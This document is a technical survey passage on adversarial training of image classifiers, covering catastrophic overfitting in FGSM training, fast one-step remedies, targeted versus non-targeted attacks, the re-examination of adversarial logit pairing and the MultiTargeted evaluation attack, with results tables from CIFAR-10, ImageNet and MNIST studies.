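One-step training often works for a while before it fails. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) described this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse to almost zero during training while accuracy on FGSM examples stays high or rises.

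Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the collapse in an 18-layer network trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass over the training data). Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every few dozen batches, and found that the steep part of the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. The table compares two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart.

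| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. After the collapse, FGSM no longer moves images towards the adversarial examples that PGD finds. Its perturbations become harmless, so the network is effectively training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rises.

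A slightly stronger attack may not reveal the problem. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, the collapsed network's accuracy rose to 86%, although ten steps broke it. Someone monitoring training with the three-step attack would have concluded that the network was improving.

### Remedies that keep a single step

Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the allowed set:

δ₀ ~ Uniform(−ε, ε)

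δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε)

Clipping sets any perturbation value outside the budget to the nearest limit. With this change, a step size of 1.25ε and several general techniques for faster training, a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training.

The toy curve shows how a random start can help. With ε = 8 and a step of 10, a start at δ₀ = −7 leads to δ = 3, the top of the hump. A start at 0 leads to 10, which clipping reduces to 8, the point FGSM reaches. With random starts, some training examples land on the hump, so training can lower the loss there.

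Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, found that random starts do not reliably prevent the collapse. They argued that random starts help mainly by shortening the perturbation. If the gradient keeps its sign, a pixel in the example above moves by 6.9 brightness steps on average, compared with 8 under plain FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance, but the collapse returns with a larger budget.

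Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises curvature directly. It adds to the training loss

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear around the image, the two gradients point the same way and the penalty is zero. On the toy curve the slope is 6 at the clean image and −10 at δ = 8, so the cosine between those points is −1 and the penalty takes its largest value, 2λ. The drawback is cost, because training must differentiate through the gradients themselves.

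N-FGSM, from *Make some noise* by de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), is much cheaper. It draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and omits the clip:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), with η ~ Uniform(−kε, kε)

With the usual settings, k = 2 and α = ε, a pixel can end up as far as 3ε from its original value. The network is therefore trained on perturbations of many sizes and is less likely to overfit to one size.

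Teymourian and colleagues adapt the step size to the curvature. Let g be the input gradient at the start of the step and g′ the gradient at the adversarial example. They compute

v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 if the loss is linear and smaller if it bends downwards. They then set the next maximum step to α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap. On the toy curve, v = −10/6, and with α₀ = 8 the formula gives a step of exactly 3, the position of the true maximum. A real loss is not a perfect parabola, so the method averages v over batches and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the maximum. It costs almost nothing extra, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply g′.

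Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image.

1. Take a batch and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Use the weight gradient to update the network.
4. Use the image gradient to move the perturbation by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip it to the budget.
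5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch until it has been through m passes, then move to the next batch.

They divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates unchanged. The perturbation develops over several passes, as in PGD, but the weights change between passes. The results below are for wide CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
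| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the free method matched the robustness of 7-step PGD training in about a seventh of the training time, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Repeating a batch too often harms the network, because it goes longer without training on other images. Shafahi and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network in about two days on four GPUs, and it had 40% accuracy against non-targeted PGD.

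### What is known about the cause

Most explanations of the collapse in robustness start from the shape of the loss around each image, which evidently curves before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the training attack. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan found a longer warning period in three runs, where the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped.

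Pan's measurements suggest why training doesn't correct the bend. Pan kept a running average of the weights during training, and the average stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back.

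In Pan's runs, the images that lost their robustness first tended to be those on which the healthy network had the smallest gap between the correct logit and the next highest. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the role of such images by dividing each batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubling the attack budget for one group to 16/255. Training remained stable when that group held high-confidence images, but a collapse became much more likely when it held low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified. This is stronger evidence about cause than the order in which images fail, because Zhao and colleagues changed one factor and observed the effect.

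*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that, after the collapse, the network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This loss could be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

These explanations are compatible, but none predicts which runs will fail. Pan found that adding measurements during training, which changes the sequence of random numbers, changed which runs collapsed.

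### Comparing step counts

Extra steps let the attack move further and correct its direction more often. Many comparisons keep the step size fixed while varying the number of steps, so they change both effects at once.

Adding attack steps clearly improves robustness when the number of steps is small. When Shafahi and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, increasing the number of steps from 2 to 7 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 17.1% to 22.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 67.9% to 59.9%.

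Goodwin and colleagues compared training with one attack step and with seven under an ℓ2 budget, using 50-layer networks and random starts. The seven-step networks did better against large perturbations, but the one-step networks did better against small ones and were still far more robust than ordinarily trained networks. However, the evaluation used only PGD, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, and they chose the epoch with the best adversarial accuracy, which would hide a later collapse in that accuracy.

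Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) give the most widely applicable rule in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained more than 150 robust networks, using 10 steps of 2/255 as their standard attack on CIFAR-10. Citing earlier work by Qin and colleagues, they note that training with fewer than 7 steps often produces networks with masked gradients unless special precautions are taken. In their own experiments, using more than 10 steps brought no significant improvement. The lower limit is consistent with Pan's finding that a collapsed network can withstand a three-step attack, since a network can distort its loss surface to defeat a few long steps more easily than many short ones.

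Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2019 study of convergence. They trained networks with 10 to 40 attack steps, each of size ε/6, and the networks were about equally robust. At that step size, 12 steps are enough to cross the whole allowed range.

They also found that a strong attack matters mainly late in training. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. They therefore proposed a schedule that starts with weak adversarial examples and gradually requires the attack to get closer to a maximum of the loss. The best number of steps may change during training, and a fixed number wastes computation early on.

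Two studies did find gains from more steps. *TAET* trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have ten times as many images as others, and used only clean images for the first 40 of 100 epochs. The results below are for ε = 8/255.

| Training steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| 20 | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 73.2% | 33.2% |
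| 40 | 73.9% | 32.2% |

The large gain is between 5 and 10 steps, and it probably has more to do with how far the attack could move each pixel than with the number of steps. The 10-step figures are identical to those in the paper for a step size of 1/255. If all the runs used that size, five steps could move a pixel by only about 5/255 from its original value, so the network never trained on perturbations that used the full budget of 8/255. Beyond 10 steps, the results rise and fall by a point or two. Training with 30 steps gave the best results but took about two and a half times as long as training with 10.

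Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, found a larger effect on ImageNet. They trained 152-layer networks with 10 or 30 steps at ε = 16/255, aiming each example at a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows accuracy under the same kind of targeted attack with different numbers of steps.

| Steps in the test attack | Trained with 10 steps | Trained with 30 steps |
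|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 29.5% | 36.2% |

A 10-step test would have shown no benefit from training with more attack steps, but a 1,000-step test showed a gain of 6.7 points. The same change raised the robust accuracy of their attention-based network from 38.7% to 46.1%. These settings differ from the CIFAR-10 experiments of Gowal and colleagues. The budget is twice as large, so the attack can move further from the original image, where a linear approximation is less accurate. There are also 1,000 classes, and the attack must reach one particular class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. The 30-step network's clean accuracy was 7 points lower, so part of the gain may come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

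Ten steps have become the convention for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 10 steps of ε/4 and describes its settings as consistent with earlier work. These steps add up to 2.5ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 2ε.

### Fast training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed dozens of one-step methods, often testing them on different networks with different training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each three times under the same conditions. Their CIFAR-10 tests used an 18-layer network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table includes the newer methods NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET, which removes label information from the training perturbations. Pan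 is also an author of LIET.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 2,937 |
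| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao used weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights from training, for the one-step methods. The last row is the fairer comparison because it uses weight averaging for PGD training too. The best one-step methods are about equal to that version of PGD under AutoAttack and take well under half the time. Several one-step methods appear to beat PGD training by a wide margin when PGD is used without weight averaging.

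The methods' ranking depends on the attack used to test them. LIET is 1.8 points ahead of averaged PGD training under PGD-50, but half a point behind under AutoAttack. Another one-step method, SSAT, falls from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack. A third, ELLE, averages 47.2% under PGD-50 and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation across its three runs is 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures, in which case PGD-50 largely failed to detect the third run's failure.

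The benchmark also makes one-step training look safer than it is. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the weights with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10, so a network that later collapsed is scored on its weights from before the collapse. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% rather than close to zero. Choosing a network this way is reasonable, but it requires regular testing with a multi-step attack during training.

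One-step methods can lose their speed advantage over PGD training on larger images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images with four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, while PGD training took 28,575. N-FGSM took 8,163 seconds and was also more robust than GradAlign, with 18.8% accuracy under AutoAttack against 17.9%. NuAT, the best one-step method in the CIFAR-10 table, reached 10.2%.

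Some recent gains appear only under PGD. Zhao and colleagues built on their findings about low-confidence images with a method that gives those images a smaller perturbation budget, as low as 4/255, and high-confidence images a larger one, up to 12/255. It also adjusts the training labels to lower the model's confidence in the most likely wrong class on misclassified images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 59.3% under PGD-50, almost 5 points above FGSM-PGI, an earlier one-step method. But under AutoAttack it scored 48.1%, slightly below FGSM-PGI's 48.6%.

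An ablation by Zhao and colleagues suggests a reason. Strengthening the label adjustment from zero to its normal level raised accuracy under PGD by 1.3 points but lowered it by 0.3 points under an attack that compares logits directly. They suggest that the adjustment generally makes it harder to push an image away from its correct class, but leaves an easier path to one particular wrong class. PGD on the cross-entropy loss can miss that path.

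*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the geometry of the FGSM step to the gradient, which takes only 2% longer than plain FGSM training. With a noisy start and a term that keeps the network's outputs consistent, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

Pan's method of November 2026 relies on the observation that averaged weights stay robust during a collapse. It starts from a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits on clean and adversarial images. After each epoch it measures validation accuracy under PGD-10, and if this is more than 8 points below its best value, it resets the weights to their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. With the reset, the average under AutoAttack was 50.5%, level with averaged PGD training.

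The reset must come quickly. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had also deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses along with the weights. Four successful runs are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

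On CIFAR-100, the method scored 27.2% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 26.9% of averaged PGD training, with roughly half the computation. The reset was never needed on this dataset, so the result is due to the underlying one-step method. Pan had to retune that method's penalty weights for CIFAR-100. When one of the penalties kept its CIFAR-10 weight, accuracy was only 11.2%.

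## Targeted and non-targeted examples

The attacks described so far are mostly non-targeted, meaning they succeed if the network predicts any wrong label. Early work on ImageNet trained and tested networks on targeted examples, each aimed at one chosen wrong class. These examples are weaker for training, and testing on them can make a network look far more robust than it is.

### The two update rules

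The PGD step given earlier is non-targeted. It raises the loss on the correct label y:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

A targeted step lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label j:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, j)) )

*Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Pesso, Bibas and Feder, 2021) gives one-step versions of the targeted and non-targeted attacks, which differ only in the label used and the sign of the gradient step. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, because making one label less likely makes the other more likely, but with three or more classes they can push an image in quite different directions.

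The table shows how strongly each rule pushes each logit up or down in the earlier network, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, if the first class is correct. The values come from differentiating the cross-entropy loss.

| Class | Probability | Non-targeted | Targeted at class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.24 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +0.09 | +0.91 |

The non-targeted rule pushes hardest towards class 2, the most likely wrong class. The targeted rule pushes class 2 down, although class 2 is much closer than the target class to overtaking the correct class.

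### Choosing the target

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, but researchers usually have no such preference and need a rule for picking the target. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) lists three conventions. In the average case, the target is a wrong class drawn at random. In the best case for the attacker, the attack tries every wrong class and keeps the easiest, and in the worst case it keeps the hardest. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, which approximates the worst case with less computation.

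Whether an attack is targeted has a large effect on measured robustness. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 73.05% under a 20-step PGD attack aimed at the least likely class, 70.11% with random targets and 53.02% with no target. The number of steps had far less effect, as doubling it from 10 to 20 changed each figure by less than a percentage point.

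Targeted attacks can also be evaluated by how often the network still gives the correct label or by how often it gives the attacker's target label. If an attack is meant to make the network label a cat as a ship, but the network labels it as a dog, the result is an error by the first measure and a failed attack by the second. The ImageNet papers discussed below mostly report the first measure.

### Why ImageNet researchers trained on random targets

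Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike. A non-targeted attack can succeed by making a network mistake one breed of dog for a very similar one, an error that an undefended network might make anyway. For this reason, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported accuracy under targeted attacks in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, citing a recommendation by Anish Athalye and colleagues. They also used targeted examples for all their adversarial training.

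In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained 101-layer and 152-layer networks on 30-step PGD examples at ε = 16/255, with a target drawn uniformly at random for each image. The attack started from the clean image in a fifth of the batches and from a random point in the rest. The plain 152-layer network was 52.5% accurate under a 10-step attack with random targets, far better than earlier ImageNet defences.

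The argument about dog breeds is reasonable as a rule for scoring attacks, since it focuses on mistakes that matter, but it doesn't carry over to training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) made this point in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, noting that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands non-targeted attacks. Athalye had also helped make the original recommendation. Training on targeted examples also departs from the min-max objective, because the attack no longer searches for the highest loss on the correct label.

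### Why a random target makes a weaker training example

Suppose a network classifies an image as a cat. The cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit and 8 higher than the ship logit, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker reduce any one gap by up to 4. An attack aimed at dog succeeds, but one aimed at ship leaves cat 4 ahead of ship and may also lower the dog logit. A target chosen at random from the incorrect classes is dog one time in nine on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it is the most vulnerable class one time in 999.

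When targets are chosen at random, most training perturbations push the input toward a class other than the one it is most easily mistaken for. The network still learns from these examples because they also lower the correct class's logit, but many have a loss well below the maximum that the min-max objective requires.

In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2023) measured the effect of random targets on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant whose loss weighs clean accuracy against stability under perturbation. They also compared choices of target for their own method, DBAT, which puts the adversarial examples of each class into a separate class and merges the two at test time.

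| Method | Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Non-targeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| Standard | Random target | About 88% | 45.94% |
| TRADES | Non-targeted | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES | Random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |
| DBAT | Non-targeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| DBAT | Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| DBAT | Least likely target | 95.67% | 34.42% |

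With random targets, standard adversarial training lost 5.58 points of robust accuracy and gained almost 3 points of clean accuracy. TRADES lost only 0.76 points of robust accuracy and gained 1.07 points of clean accuracy. One possible reason is that TRADES penalises any change in the network's output under perturbation, so even an example aimed at a remote class is useful. In all three methods, clean accuracy rose as robust accuracy fell, as expected from a weaker training attack.

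Levi and Kontorovich chose random targets for DBAT, despite the loss of robustness, because they wanted varied examples for the new adversarial classes. They also chose them because a non-targeted attack on a cat could move it into the "adversarial cat" class, which is not a mistake. Neither reason applies to ordinary PGD training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known failure of a defence built on targeted examples is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed in March 2018. Ordinary adversarial training gives a clean image and its adversarial version the same label, but nothing in the loss reflects that the two are closer to each other than to other images of that class. Logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between their logits:

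J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖²

Here J is the usual cross-entropy loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, m is the number of images in the batch, f gives the logits, and x′ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On small images, the penalty raised accuracy under white-box PGD modestly, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The gain was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy at budgets of up to 16/255 was 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 27.9% with it. The best earlier defence had an accuracy of 1.5%.

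That figure was the lowest result from a suite of eight attacks. The attacks differed in their details, but all were targeted at either a random class or the least likely class, and none took more than 10 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues published their re-examination that July. They downloaded the released ImageNet network and ran its own evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell sharply. They then ran their own standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets at ε = 16/255, the network's accuracy was 0.6%, and it predicted the target class 98.6% of the time. With no target, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network performed about as badly.

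Plots of the loss around test images help explain why the short attacks failed. In places, logit pairing made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region but still reached an adversarial example.

The 10-step limit was the main weakness of the original test, since long attacks with random targets were enough to break the network. The choice of target probably weakened the test further, because an attack needs more steps to reach a distant class.

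Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, later trained such networks again with the published settings. They obtained 38.1% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 2.1% under 2,000 steps, both with random targets. This agrees with the re-examination and makes it unlikely that the released network was just weaker than the unreleased ones.

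They then changed the settings one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but training with 30 attack steps instead of the original 10 raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%. The next table compares logit pairing with simpler kinds of training on the same 152-layer architecture. All figures are for 2,000-step attacks with random targets at ε = 16/255.

| Training images | 5 training steps | 10 training steps | 30 training steps |
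|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 35.9% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | 0.0% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial, with logit pairing | 0.3% | 3.3% | 23.0% |

Logit pairing added about 2 points at best, while leaving out the clean images added 18. Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation. Clean and adversarial images produce different batch averages, and the network did badly when it used one set for both. Once they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, training on the mixture gave 38.3% accuracy with 30 steps. Adding logit pairing lowered this to 35.3%.

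PGD training on adversarial images alone could give ImageNet networks real robustness to long targeted attacks. Xie and colleagues' 152-layer network also had "denoising" blocks, which average features across the image to remove noise that the perturbation causes inside the network. It kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps of an attack with random targets. But when *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) tested the network with a non-targeted attack at the same budget of 16/255, its accuracy was 7.5%, and no method in that comparison reached 8%.

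### Attacking every class in turn

A single targeted attack is a poor test because it covers only one kind of mistake. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes MultiTargeted, a non-targeted attack that runs a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn and counts the network as fooled if any run produces any error.

A run aimed at class j raises the gap between two logits:

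z_j − z_y

For each wrong class i, the gap z_i − z_y is the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct class y. The network makes a mistake when any of these gaps is positive. An ordinary non-targeted attack can also use them, by increasing the largest gap, called the margin loss, at each step. However, the class with the largest gap at the starting point may be one that no allowed perturbation can make the network predict.

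A three-class example from the paper shows how this happens. The numbers here are only for illustration. The input is a single value that an attacker can change by δ, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the correct class is 0. The gaps are

z₁ − z₀ = −1 + 0.5δ

z₂ − z₀ = −1 − 1.5δ

Class 1 can never be predicted, because its gap is still −0.5 at δ = 1. Class 2 is predicted at δ = −1, where its gap is 0.5. If PGD on the margin loss starts at a positive δ, class 1 has the larger gap, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and stays there with the image still correctly classified. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves to δ = −1 and succeeds.

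Ordinary PGD succeeds from half of the possible starting points, so two random restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class. The run aimed at class 2 moves to δ = −1 from any starting point, so it always succeeds. In a more extreme version of the example, with a smaller useful starting region, two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed only 25% of the time.

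By the same reasoning, with C classes, MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find the best possible attack within C − 1 restarts if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed set and the set is convex, as a pixel budget is. Each gap is then linear too, so any local maximum is also global, and gradient steps will reach it from any start. The worst perturbation is the one that gives the highest maximum across all the gaps. The margin and cross-entropy losses offer no such guarantee, since both can have several local maxima even when the network is linear.

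Gowal and colleagues also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an attack was possible, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more classes, ordinary PGD again did worst when few wrong classes were reachable. A good defence leaves few wrong classes reachable, so ordinary PGD overstates robustness most for the networks that are hardest to fool.

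The guarantee depends on linearity, so it does not hold for deep networks, and one can construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close enough to linear around their input images for MultiTargeted to have an advantage. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is much less linear, ordinary PGD did slightly better with the same amount of computation.

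Targeting all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would take a lot of computation. A faster version of the attack targets only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. With only two targets, it outperformed ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested, with equal computation for both attacks.

MultiTargeted is mainly used for testing. Training on its examples would take 91 gradient computations per weight update on CIFAR-10 (10 steps for each of nine wrong classes, plus one for the update itself), compared with 11 for ordinary PGD training.

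### How the attack changes the verdict

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used MultiTargeted to test networks trained on CIFAR-10 and extra unlabelled images. Their strongest network was 63.65% accurate under a 20-step version of FGSM, 61.10% under non-targeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, although MultiTargeted used 20 restarts for each target class and so needed nine times the computation of the non-targeted attack. Uesato and colleagues also tried non-targeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or 100,000 steps per image. It did slightly worse than their 4,000-step version, while MultiTargeted needed 36,000 steps. More random starts don't help much if nearly all of them lead to the same poor local maximum of the loss.

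Comparisons between defences often don't hold under a stronger attack, because the attack lowers some networks' accuracy more than others'. The networks in this table all have the same depth.

| Training | FGSM, 20 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| With 100,000 unlabelled images | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| With 200,000 unlabelled images | 62.18% | 53.35% |
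| With 500,000 unlabelled images | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Every network trained with extra images outperforms TRADES under the weaker attack. Under MultiTargeted, the network with 100,000 extra images loses almost all of its 2.3-point lead, and the one with 500,000 falls 3.6 points behind TRADES.

The denoising network's advantage also depended on the attack. Xie and colleagues found that it beat the plain 152-layer network by 3.2 points, 55.7% to 52.5%, under 10-step attacks with random targets. It also did better under ordinary non-targeted PGD, but the two networks were level under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't contradict the original result, which concerned random targets. They suggested that denoising leaves fewer wrong classes within reach, which is when ordinary PGD is most likely to miss them. Denoising may well help against an attacker who needs one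 particular wrong answer, but there is little evidence that it helps against one who will accept any wrong answer.

### Which kind of attack is stronger

Researchers disagree about whether targeted attacks are stronger than non-targeted ones. According to Lindqvist, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner held that targeted attacks are stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker. Lindqvist's own experiments, with random targets, agreed with Kurakin's results.

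Most of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "stronger". A targeted attack is stronger in the sense that producing a chosen wrong answer is harder than producing any wrong answer. But for a fixed image and budget, every targeted success is also a non-targeted success, and the reverse is not true. A perfect non-targeted attack would therefore fool the network at least as often as a perfect attack on any single class, which makes attacking one random target a weaker test of robust accuracy.

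Trying all the targets removes this disadvantage. A perfect non-targeted attack would do equally well, since both look for any error. In practice, trying all the targets usually works better because each gap between two logits is easier to maximise than a loss that combines all the classes.

Recent work suggests that much of this practical advantage comes from factors other than the use of targets. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity studied APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is used for both targeted and non-targeted attacks in AutoAttack. The non-targeted version can maximise cross-entropy or a ratio of logit differences. The ratio divides the gap between the best wrong class and the correct class by the spread among the top logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't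 change it.

Their improved attack starts the search with cross-entropy and then maximises the ratio. For the first few steps of the main search, it also pushes each image away from its tenth most likely class, until the class in tenth place stops changing. The table gives the accuracy of robust networks of the same architecture under 100-step attacks at ε = 8/255, with running times in seconds for the last two.

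| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | Improved non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% (275 s) | 67.29% (1,938 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% (215 s) | 38.81% (1,241 s) |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% (742 s) | 64.02% (4,965 s) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% (648 s) | 31.28% (3,294 s) |

Non-targeted APGD on cross-entropy overstates accuracy by 3 to 6 points compared with the targeted attack. Changing the loss and the initialisation removes most of that error without targeting a class, and takes between a fifth and a seventh of the time. The targeted attack is the strongest on all four datasets, but on three of them it leads by at most 0.15 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing the non-targeted attack in AutoAttack that maximises the ratio with their own, and keeping the targeted attack.

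## What a PGD-trained network learns

PGD training changes how a network classifies images as well as how often it gets them right. In a small network, the change is visible in the weights. Mądry and colleagues compared three MNIST networks with the same architecture. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 and differed only in their random initial weights.

### Thresholds in the MNIST network

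The first layer of each network has 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. The PGD-trained networks used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this looks at one pixel at a time, so it cannot detect an edge or a curve. Together with the bias and the ReLU unit that follow, it computes

ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel's brightness and α and β are learned constants. The output is zero for dark pixels and rises with brightness above a threshold.

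Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the output stays at zero. The attacker can darken a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.2. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so the filter erases changes to the background and keeps the digit's strokes.

The second layer therefore received three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. Its weights were also relatively sparse. The last layers of the two PGD-trained networks had very uneven biases for the ten digits, in much the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggested that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack and that the networks had learned to predict them more cautiously.

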